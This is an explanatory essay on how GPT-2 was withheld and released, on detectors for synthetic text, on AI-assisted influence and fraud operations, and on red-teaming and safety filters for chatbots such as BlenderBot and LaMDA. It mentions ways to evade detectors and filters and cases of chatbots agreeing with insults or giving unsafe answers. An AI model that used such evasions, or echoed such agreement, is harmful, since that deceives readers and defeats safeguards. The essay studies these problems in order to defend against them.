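The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, collected from links posted on Reddit that users had rated well enough. Given an opening, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more.

OpenAI published some impressive samples that its staff had chosen by hand. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water, but about half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. Someone who wanted 100 fake articles on such a subject might have had to generate 200 and read them all, which would still have been much quicker than writing 100.

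OpenAI named four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these things, but OpenAI worried that language models would make them cheaper and let people tailor the text to each reader.

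If a fraudster poses as a company's boss and sends the same email to 10,000 employees, a spam filter can block the remaining copies as soon as a few people report it. Writing a different email to each employee, at ten minutes apiece, would take him about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. A language model could write all 10,000 in a small fraction of that time.

OpenAI demonstrated something close to one of these uses by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, so that a user could ask for a review with a given star rating and product category. It demonstrated nothing similar for impersonation. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, came to regret this. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each misuse on its list, which made its warning harder to trust.

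In an August 2019 report for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues ranked possible misusers in three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier, like Tay's users, might be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. Those in the middle tier could program moderately well and might build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling websites with spam. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, including those that work for governments.

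OpenAI's decision to withhold the model mattered most to the middle tier, who could run and fine-tune a model but might not be able to afford to train one. A government that wants a model like GPT-2 can pay for one. Most people in the lowest tier could not have used the weights even if OpenAI had published them, unless somebody else built a simple website around the model.

### Four releases in nine months

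In February OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training data, its training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not promise to release anything more. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI did not switch to what it called a staged release until May. By November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan", which makes the process sound more settled than it had been at the start.

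| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

OpenAI could not recall a model's weights once it had released them. After each release, it looked for signs of misuse while selected researchers studied the larger versions in private.

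In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million version. It had asked how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work this took, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It had also looked for misuse and asked experts about misuse it could not observe. OpenAI concluded that this version was much less risky than the full model, and that many other organizations could already train one as good.

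Four research groups then worked with OpenAI. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. OpenAI also published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four model sizes for other researchers.

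OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which announced the August release, said that the full model would probably come out within a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. OpenAI did not say how believable the text would have to be, or how many cases of abuse it would take, for the full model to stay private. This left it free to release the model after almost any result short of a scandal.

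Watching the smaller versions for misuse was also a limited test, because spammers have no reason to use a model that writes worse than their existing templates. If they would start only once the text was good enough, a few months without misuse of the half-size GPT-2 would reveal little about how the full model would be used. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent.

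### How believable the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had generated several articles and chosen which to show, as a propagandist probably would, so the 72 per cent measures the model and an editor working together. In its announcement of the 774-million-parameter release, OpenAI said that this and similar research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

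To inform OpenAI's November decision, researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The average ratings, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version released in May, 6.72 for the 774-million version released in August and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

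That makes sense if the question is how much harm one more release would add, given that the 774-million version was already public. But a developer can use this reasoning to justify releasing almost anything in small enough steps. If OpenAI had trained ten more models, each 0.19 points more credible than the last, the same argument would have supported releasing all of them, even the final one, which would have scored 8.81. OpenAI had not set a fixed limit, which would have prevented this.

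The scores also say little about persuasion. A reader may find an article about a corrupt mayor perfectly credible and forget it by lunchtime.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This supported OpenAI's original worry, but it didn't show that any group planned to use GPT-2 this way, or that anyone would join a movement because of what a model wrote. It also showed that by publishing the weights, OpenAI gave up the ability to stop people from fine-tuning the model on such writing.

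### Why a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time is not enough

If software could reliably detect synthetic text, a social network could label or remove it, and mass-produced deception would be much less of a threat. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web pages. It caught about 95 per cent of the text that the full GPT-2 produced. OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on the detector alone. In August, it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

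The reason for such a demanding figure is that most posts come from people. Suppose that 1 per cent of posts on a forum are synthetic, and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of post. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are by people, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of those, which is 495. The share of flagged posts that really are synthetic is

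95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent.

More than five out of six flagged posts would come from people, and a forum that deleted them all would drive away far more users than bots. With the same mix of posts, higher accuracy changes the result as follows:

| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

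The answer depends just as much on how common synthetic posts are. If they made up half of the forum's posts, the 95 per cent detector would be right about 95 per cent of the posts it flagged. So a detector like this is least useful while machine-written posts are still rare.

A forum can do better by judging accounts rather than single posts. A person who writes 40 posts will have about two flagged by mistake, while a bot that writes 40 will have about 38 flagged, so the two are easy to tell apart. This works only if the errors are spread fairly evenly across writers. A person with a stiff, formulaic style, perhaps because English is their third language, might have most of their posts flagged. OpenAI recommended combining detection with human judgment and information about a text other than its wording, which could include when an account was created and how often it posts.

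Deceivers can also adapt. OpenAI found that larger models' writing was harder to detect, and that its detector became less accurate when someone fine-tuned the model or changed the method used to select each word. It published the detector to help researchers, though it acknowledged that this would also help people evade it. A spammer could run each message through the detector and send only those that passed.

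OpenAI also gave detection as a reason for publishing the full model, since researchers could use it to study and recognize its output. This reason is slightly weak because OpenAI had already published a large collection of that output in May. But the weights let researchers test detectors against fine-tuned versions of the model, which they could not do with the fixed collection.

### The critics, and OpenAI's replies

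Many AI researchers disliked the February decision. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*, critics including François Chollet, who created the popular machine-learning programming library Keras, called it a publicity stunt that spread fear. Others thought it ironic that a non-profit called OpenAI was closing off its work. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of news stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI had not used in its announcement.

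OpenAI got a lot of attention. Clark said five years later that the staff had become obsessed with GPT-2 because they saw in it the larger models that would follow. They had trained several sizes and watched the results improve as the models grew. Clark was a participant, and participants tend to remember their own motives favorably. An honest warning and a publicity stunt would have looked much the same in February, so OpenAI's later actions are better evidence. It shared the model with outside researchers, published unfavorable findings about its own detector, and released the weights, none of which it would have needed to do if it only wanted headlines.

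Researchers also complained that OpenAI was obstructing their work. It had reported record scores on seven of eight standard language tests, but outsiders could not check them without the model that had achieved them. OpenAI had published a paper, the smallest model and, later, a legal agreement for sharing larger ones, but it still chose who could examine its claims. A group at Brown University tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers to clarify details of the model and its tests, but could not reach them.

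Some people defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media was easier than ever, and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release without reaching a verdict. It said that assessing misuse properly would take people from several fields who knew the history of similar problems.

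OpenAI had borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from one such field, computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. The comparison fits GPT-2 only in part, because no software update could make people more sceptical of what they read. OpenAI could only hope that readers would become more sceptical during the delay.

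The most damaging objection was that withholding the model was futile, since others could build their own. OpenAI already knew in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

This worked for about six months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own larger models. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as OpenAI's.

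Then two master's students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica of GPT-2 with two colleagues. *OpenGPT-2* states that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code from Grover, the University of Washington team's model, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by following Reddit links. The replica predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Training it would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided the computing power.

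Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it was not. They also thought a public release would help people defend themselves, because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from other language models. OpenAI's results give this only limited support. Text from a larger model made better training material for a detector, but the detector was still not good enough.

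The replica is strong evidence that withholding GPT-2 could not keep it from a determined group, but weaker evidence that anybody could have had it, because the students had a university behind them, working code to start from and free computing power, which few spammers could expect. Still, shared restraint lasts only until one capable group disagrees with it, as these students openly did. People kept using their recreated dataset after the dispute. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month.

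Clark suspects that the delay backfired, and that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because they would have been less eager to prove the company wrong. His explanation fits the Brown project, whose announcement was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", but it fits Grover less well, since that team was studying fake news and kept its largest models private.

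### "No strong evidence of misuse"

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know about every threat.

Supporters of the delay could say that it had worked, and critics could say that there had never been any danger. The finding supports neither claim, because several different situations would have produced it:

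- Spammers wanted the full model and could not get it.
- They could have used the smaller versions but found that these wrote too badly to be worth the trouble.
- They did use GPT-2, and nobody noticed. OpenAI could not see what people did with weights they had downloaded, and its detector was unreliable.

The first case is the only one in which the delay prevented anything. No comparison exists between what happened and what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, so it is not known whether that case applied.

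From November on, anyone could download the full model. If the delay had been preventing widespread deception, that deception should have appeared fairly soon afterwards. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on OpenAI's list had come true, but mostly much later and with significantly better models. That suggests GPT-2 was not good enough, or not easy enough to use, to be worth misusing on a large scale, in which case the delay probably prevented little. Undetected misuse remains possible, although it would have had to stay hidden for years.

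The delay may have had benefits besides preventing misuse. It led to the Cornell and Middlebury studies, a public detector, and some practice at sharing models under contract. OpenAI could have paid for most of this research while the model was public, but it might have felt less urgency to do so.

The delay could not have lasted anyway, because training the model soon became much cheaper. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly calculates that the same training would cost $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported that anyone could by then train the smallest version from scratch in an hour and a half.

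### What deceivers did with better models

Since 2024, AI companies have published regular reports on the people they catch misusing their models. They can do this because most users now reach the models through the companies' own servers, as they did with GPT-3's API from 2020, so staff can examine what suspicious customers type. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

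These reports show which kinds of deception exist but not how common they are, because each company sees only its own customers, reports only those it caught, and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Even so, the reports allow a rough check of OpenAI's 2019 forecast.

The closest match to the fear of mass-produced fake news is an operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the operation used Anthropic's model Claude to run about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. Anthropic found at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Software put Claude's output straight into the publishing system, added the names of invented journalists,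 and could rewrite one story for readers with different politics. This is almost exactly what OpenAI had described in 2019, though most of the articles drew little response from real people.

Other operations ran into the same trouble. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a Russian-linked group that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for social media. Some got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The quality of the writing could hardly explain the difference.

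In August 2026 OpenAI reported on a supposed research institute that Russian users of ChatGPT had been promoting. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that most of the institute's posts reached few people. The users had advertised the institute's articles with ChatGPT but had not written them with it. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Copying takes even less effort than generating text, and the stolen articles were by real scholars.

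The influence campaign that OpenAI considers the most effective it has disrupted relied largely on people. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reported in October 2026 that the Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre hired local staff, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five on a six-point scale, compared with two for the French agency's 70 websites, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result of the operation.

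OpenAI announced an Iranian case at the same time, in which operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and write emails pitching them to editors. They used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) described as small to medium outlets. They also produced batches of political comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reported that few people seemed to respond to them. The operators also appear to have exaggerated their success in internal reports, so the people paying for the propaganda may not know how well it works.

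In 2019, OpenAI assumed that the cost of writing was a large part of what held propagandists back. In these cases, at least, getting anyone to read and believe the articles was harder than writing them, because even a language model that can write 8,913 articles doesn't give propagandists a newspaper that people already trust.

Fraud is different because a swindler has to talk to each victim separately, often for weeks, and pay for every hour of that work. In February 2026 OpenAI described a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked on the ads. Staff then took over with ChatGPT's help and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The supervisors wrote in Chinese and the workers in Indonesian, so they also used ChatGPT to translate.

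OpenAI estimated that the agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The swindlers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify, suggested that they were making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI thought that targeted advertisements had done much to bring in victims, but the generated text clearly saved the swindlers work by giving them cheap, fluent conversation in a language they may not have spoken. The 2019 warnings about impersonation and fraud have therefore proved more accurate than the one about fake news.

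Clark thinks that OpenAI also misjudged who would use the technology. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with it, but few organizations were as skilled or as rich. Misuse spread mainly when tools such as ChatGPT became simple enough for anyone to use. He also thinks that the most disruptive use of language models, at least up to 2024, was filling the web with poor articles to make money, which nobody had put on the list. The people who do this do not necessarily mean to deceive anyone, so a search for malicious actors would miss most of them.

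### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich deceived Reddit users to try to measure how well undisclosed bots persuade people. Threat reports cannot show this, because bot operators rarely measure it honestly. The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind.

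Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used language models to write comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the bots' personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

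The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. That rate means little without knowing how often people earned deltas in the same discussions. The forum also attracts users who have said they are open to changing their minds, so the rate would probably be much lower among strangers arguing about football, for example. A delta also doesn't show whether someone still held the new view a month later.

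The experiment is better evidence about detection. No user of the forum reported the bots while the experiment was running, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). But Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Spam filters often look at how an account behaves, so the accounts' posting habits, rather than the wording of their comments, may have exposed them. In 2019, OpenAI had recommended looking at such behavior instead of relying on the wording alone.

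The forum's moderators called the study psychological manipulation. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands, while the researchers argued that the value of understanding AI persuasion outweighed the intrusion. Their defence is weaker because they could have studied persuasion without deceiving people in a live discussion. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on an offline archive of the same forum. Researchers can use an archive to compare a model's arguments with people's, though not to test whether real users would notice a bot.

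The invented life stories may have done as much harm as the arguments, because users who learn of them have reason to doubt the next real survivor who posts.

### What control over a model can prevent

With ChatGPT, unlike GPT-2, OpenAI can close accounts, and the model can refuse requests. But this control is limited. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Those progress reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the operators ran on their own machines.

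This is the top tier of OpenAI's 2019 list, and neither withholding weights nor closing accounts did much to stop it. Closing accounts probably does more against a small group that depends on one company's chatbot, although the group can try to open new accounts or switch to a model with public weights. The refusal did help OpenAI learn about the campaign and tell the public, because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

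## Tests, filters and restricted access

A company could test a risky chatbot for known faults, filter its replies, or let only some people use it, instead of withholding it entirely or releasing it as it was. How much each measure helped depended on the fault.

### Three ways to fail

Dinan and colleagues divided chatbot failures into three groups. One is the instigator effect, or Tay effect, in which the chatbot itself introduces the offensive content. In their example, Tay swore about hating feminists and wanted them to burn in hell. A word filter, which blocks any message containing a word on a list, would catch this post because of the swearword. The same post without the swearword would be just as hateful but would probably get through.

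In the yea-sayer effect, the chatbot goes along with a user's offensive remark. When researchers told Microsoft's Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". No sensible list of banned words would catch either the remark or the reply. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, because ELIZA repeated people's own phrases back to them, though the name usually refers to people's tendency to read understanding into a program.

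The impostor effect occurs when a chatbot gives unsafe advice in a serious situation. For example, Siri answered a question about mixing alcohol and OxyContin by setting an alarm for ten o'clock. A word filter would not block that reply, because a message about an alarm contains no prohibited words. To prevent the mistake, the program would have to detect that the question was dangerous.

### What the automatic tests found

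Dinan and colleagues assembled a set of free, automatic tests and ran them on DialoGPT, GPT-2 and BlenderBot, Facebook's open-domain chatbot from 2020. To look for the instigator effect, they gave each program 180 messages of each of four kinds. Three tools then checked the replies: a word list, a classifier (here, a model trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe), and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. At least one tool flagged these shares of the replies:

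| Messages | BlenderBot (2.7 billion weights) | DialoGPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly small talk | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Ordinary tweets | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Offensive remarks | 28% | 44% | 41% |
| Deliberate goading | 23% | 19% | 36% |

BlenderBot did best with friendly users. Facebook had fine-tuned it on conversations between paid workers, many of whom were told to be pleasant. The fine-tuning helped much less when the other speaker was unpleasant.

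The software probably undercounted unacceptable replies to goading. For another Facebook study, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had people judge replies to the same 180 hostile conversations. The judges found 45 per cent of BlenderBot's replies and 38 per cent of DialoGPT's unacceptable to some degree, about twice the share the software flagged.

On 500 messages that people had labelled, the word list found 7 per cent of the offensive ones, compared with 35 per cent for Perspective and 49 per cent for the classifier. Of the messages the word list flagged, 94 per cent were offensive, compared with 70 per cent for the classifier. The classifier's false alarms included BlenderBot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine.

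Some of the errors mainly affect particular groups. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on common hate-speech collections labelled tweets by self-identified African Americans offensive up to twice as often as other people's. Their own word list included "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so a strict filter could stop gay users from talking about themselves.

To test for the yea-sayer effect, the researchers gave the programs 510 insulting generalizations, such as "Women are foolish". A classifier given both the insult and the reply flagged 25 per cent of BlenderBot's replies, 72 per cent of DialoGPT's and 89 per cent of GPT-2's. Small changes in the wording of an insult could change the reply. BlenderBot answered "Women are foolish" by saying that men could be just as foolish, but when the user wrote "usually foolish", it began its reply with "I know, right?"

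Agreement was hard to detect automatically. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase typical of Reddit, and went on to agree with the insult. A test that treated words like "don't" as a sign of disagreement therefore passed nearly all of them. Three of the researchers read 75 exchanges and decided that agreement was the wrong thing to measure, because a chatbot that answers a racist remark with "I'm not sure what you mean" has not responded well even though it hasn't agreed.

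In 2021, the researchers had no test for the impostor effect, the failure most likely to kill someone. They knew of no freely available software that could spot a request for medical advice, a threat of self-harm or an emergency in a conversation with a chatbot. They urged others to build some, so that a program could recognize these messages and give an answer written by experts, such as the number for the emergency services.

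### A filter on both sides of the conversation

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of making BlenderBot safer. They first paid people to try to provoke unsafe replies from it and other chatbots. Many of the workers initially just swore, which existing filters caught easily. The researchers then suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects, which drew more unsafe replies. The workers improved with practice. They also did better later in a conversation, probably because they had learned that chatbot's weaknesses.

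The researchers collected 5,784 of these conversations and used most of them to train a classifier. The classifier checked each message from the user in the context of the conversation, then checked BlenderBot's reply the same way. If it flagged either, the program discarded the reply and suggested a new subject, chosen at random from 1,087 harmless ones. When one user said he made fun of old people because they were gross, BlenderBot agreed that they were gross without the filter, but offered to talk about the pop singer Gary Numan with it.

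Checking the user's message is a simple way to deal with the yea-sayer effect, because a program that never replies to an insult does not have to detect whether a reply would agree with it.

People judged the following shares of replies acceptable in the 180 hostile conversations:

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Trained to change the subject by itself | 78.3% |
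| Filter with an ordinary classifier | 87.2% |
| Filter with a classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

People enjoyed talking to the filtered versions in the last two rows about as much as to the original. In friendly conversations, the classifier trained on attacks changed the subject in only 0.3 per cent of replies. The topic filter, which blocked subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, raised this to 4.8 per cent.

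Banning words did much less. When the researchers stopped BlenderBot from using any word on a list, the share of its replies flagged by a classifier in Reddit conversations fell only from 10.0 to 9.1 per cent. A longer list reduced it to 7.9 per cent. The model could still form an offensive reply from permitted words.

Xu and colleagues asked whether a failure rate of 3.4 per cent under attack was low enough for a public release. A troll can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts works is

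1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50 per cent.

Since the paid attackers improved as they went along, a persistent troll might do better than this. Tay faced a crowd of them.

Changing the subject can also be a bad answer. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers trained BlenderBot to respond to a user who says "I hate everyone" by suggesting a chat about Party City, a chain of party shops. That is a reasonable reply to a troll, but a depressed teenager might type the same words. Xu and colleagues did not study how a chatbot should answer people who talk about harming themselves. Zo had a similar problem when it refused to discuss a user being bullied for her religion.

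The filter is also a separate program, so anyone who downloads BlenderBot's weights can run the model without it. This was one reason Xu and colleagues tried training the model to change the subject by itself. That training was harder to remove, but the model gave an unacceptable reply to more than one hostile message in five, and the filter remained the most effective protection they found.

### LaMDA's safety training

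Google trained LaMDA to act as its own filter. Thoppilan and colleagues drew up safety objectives from Google's published principles, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Paid workers then held 8,000 conversations with the chatbot. They talked naturally in some, raised sensitive subjects in others, and in the rest tried to make it violate the objectives. Other workers rated the replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of three raters found no violation.

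The engineers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings in much the same way as it predicted words. Given a conversation, a reply and the label "unsafe", the model had to predict whether a 0 or a 1 came next. In use, LaMDA produced several possible replies, rated the safety of each, and discarded any that fell below a threshold. It ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

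and sent the highest-scoring one to the user. The formula favours sense over sparkle. A plain reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.1, and narrowly beats a livelier but less sensible one with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which scores 3.0.

Google also had the model rate 2.5 million messages from its original training data, then fine-tuned it on the 800,000 rated safe and of good quality.

The team tested LaMDA on 1,458 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. The largest model's share of safe replies rose from 88.0 to 94.6 per cent, and to 95.2 per cent in the final version, which could also look up facts.

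Making the model bigger had improved safety much less than this training did. Before the training, a model with 2 billion weights gave safe replies 84.8 per cent of the time, and one with 137 billion did so 88.0 per cent of the time. After it, the smaller model reached 93.8 per cent. The ratings and other human-labelled examples amounted to less than 0.001 per cent of the original training data, so a company that could afford to build a large chatbot could easily afford the safety training.

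Looking up facts helps against the impostor effect, because a chatbot that checks its claims is less likely to invent a safe dose of a medicine. The share of LaMDA's factual claims that raters could trace to a reliable source rose from 58 to 73 per cent, which still left more than a quarter untraced. In one conversation, a user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly answered that he had not, and repeated this when pressed. But when the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, it said he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

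Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their testers found common faults rather than rare ones, and that the ratings did not cover slow effects such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. They also warned that someone could use a model like LaMDA to imitate how a particular person talks. A safety rating would probably not catch this, because each reply in a good imitation might be polite.

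### Eight questions before a release

No filter was perfect, so developers still had to decide whether a chatbot was fit to release. Dinan and colleagues offered eight questions to help them and applied these to two imaginary cases. In one, researchers publish a chatbot's weights so that others can build on it. In the other, they also put a small demonstration on a website. The table summarizes what Dinan and colleagues suggested.

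| Question | Publishing the weights | Small public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| What is the release for? | To let other researchers repeat and extend the work | To study how people talk to the chatbot, or to show the public what it can and cannot do |
| Who will use it? | Mostly people with technical skills, in unknown numbers | Anyone, but the developers can limit the numbers |
| What good or harm could it do? | Compare it with earlier research; imagine how a novelist would make it a dystopia | The same |
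| What do tests show? | Measure how often it misbehaves, with software or human judges | The same, plus a trial with a small group similar to the intended users |
| Who outside the team can advise? | Other researchers and possible users, perhaps at a workshop | People who take part in the trial |
| What rules will apply? | A restrictive licence, release on request, or a staged release | A minimum age, a password, a cap on users, and the power to cut people off |
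| What do users need to know? | The intended use and the test results, in a technical document | That it is a machine, who runs it and what may go wrong, in a short notice |
| How can users report faults? | On a public page that the developers watch | Through the website itself |

The most important difference between a demonstration and published weights is that developers can take a faulty demonstration offline but cannot recall the weights. Releasing weights only on request gives developers some control over who gets a copy, though Dinan and colleagues warn that reviewing every request could take a lot of work.

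The questions do not specify which answers should stop a release. A team could find that its chatbot agrees with a quarter of all insults, disclose this in a technical document, and publish anyway. Dinan and colleagues did not want their framework to block useful research except in extreme circumstances. Three of the seven worked at Facebook, which had already published BlenderBot's weights, so a stricter rule would have been surprising.

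### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's report about releasing GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face, sorted the ways of releasing a model into six levels. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered them from closed to open:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged | The model in steps over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
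| Hosted | A website or app where they can type to the model | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| API | A connection to the model for their own programs | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything behind them | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Making a model more open lets outsiders learn more about its faults, but its makers can do less about misuse. A closed model is easier to control, but it lets a few rich companies decide what the technology does, and the public has to take their word for how safe it is. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, companies more often closed or limited access to language models, especially the powerful ones.

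At most of these levels, a company can also either open access to everyone or approve each user. Approval is a weak protection once people have the files. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

The levels do not quite form a single scale. A staged release is a timetable that may end with the whole model available to download, as GPT-2's did. A company can also use several levels at once, as Facebook did with BlenderBot 3.

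### BlenderBot, in two releases

In April 2020 Facebook released three sizes of BlenderBot, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion weights. Microsoft had published DialoGPT a few months earlier without the code needed to hold a conversation, but Facebook supplied a script for talking to BlenderBot, with a safety filter built in. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) admitted that the team had "not mitigated all safety issues" and argued that publishing the models would help others understand and fix them.

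Outside researchers did use the models that companies released. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) could not include Google's Meena because the public had no access to it, so it tested BlenderBot. The middle-sized version ran on the researchers' own computer and took about 30 seconds per reply. The safety studies by Xu and colleagues and Dinan and colleagues also relied on models whose weights were public. As a result, researchers documented BlenderBot's faults in detail, while Meena's stayed largely unknown outside Google. That could give a company worried mainly about its reputation an unfortunate reason to keep its models private.

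Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, went further on 5 August 2022, when it put a chatbot with 175 billion weights on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explained that it could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Meta planned to improve it with what users told it. According to the project's page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, anyone could download versions with 3 billion and 30 billion weights, but people had to ask for the largest. Meta said in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that it would share the largest version with academic researchers, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Most individuals could not have run that version because it needed 384 gigabytes of graphics memory.

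Microsoft had advertised Tay as a chatbot that learned from the public. Meta tried to avoid a repeat of Tay by looking at each user's behaviour across all their conversations and giving less weight to feedback from those who seemed to be misleading its chatbot. It also limited the website to adults in the United States, who had to tick a box saying they understood that the chatbot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke offensive ones. Trolls could still tick the box, but when a screenshot appeared in the press, Meta could point out that it had warned people, which Microsoft could not do with Tay.

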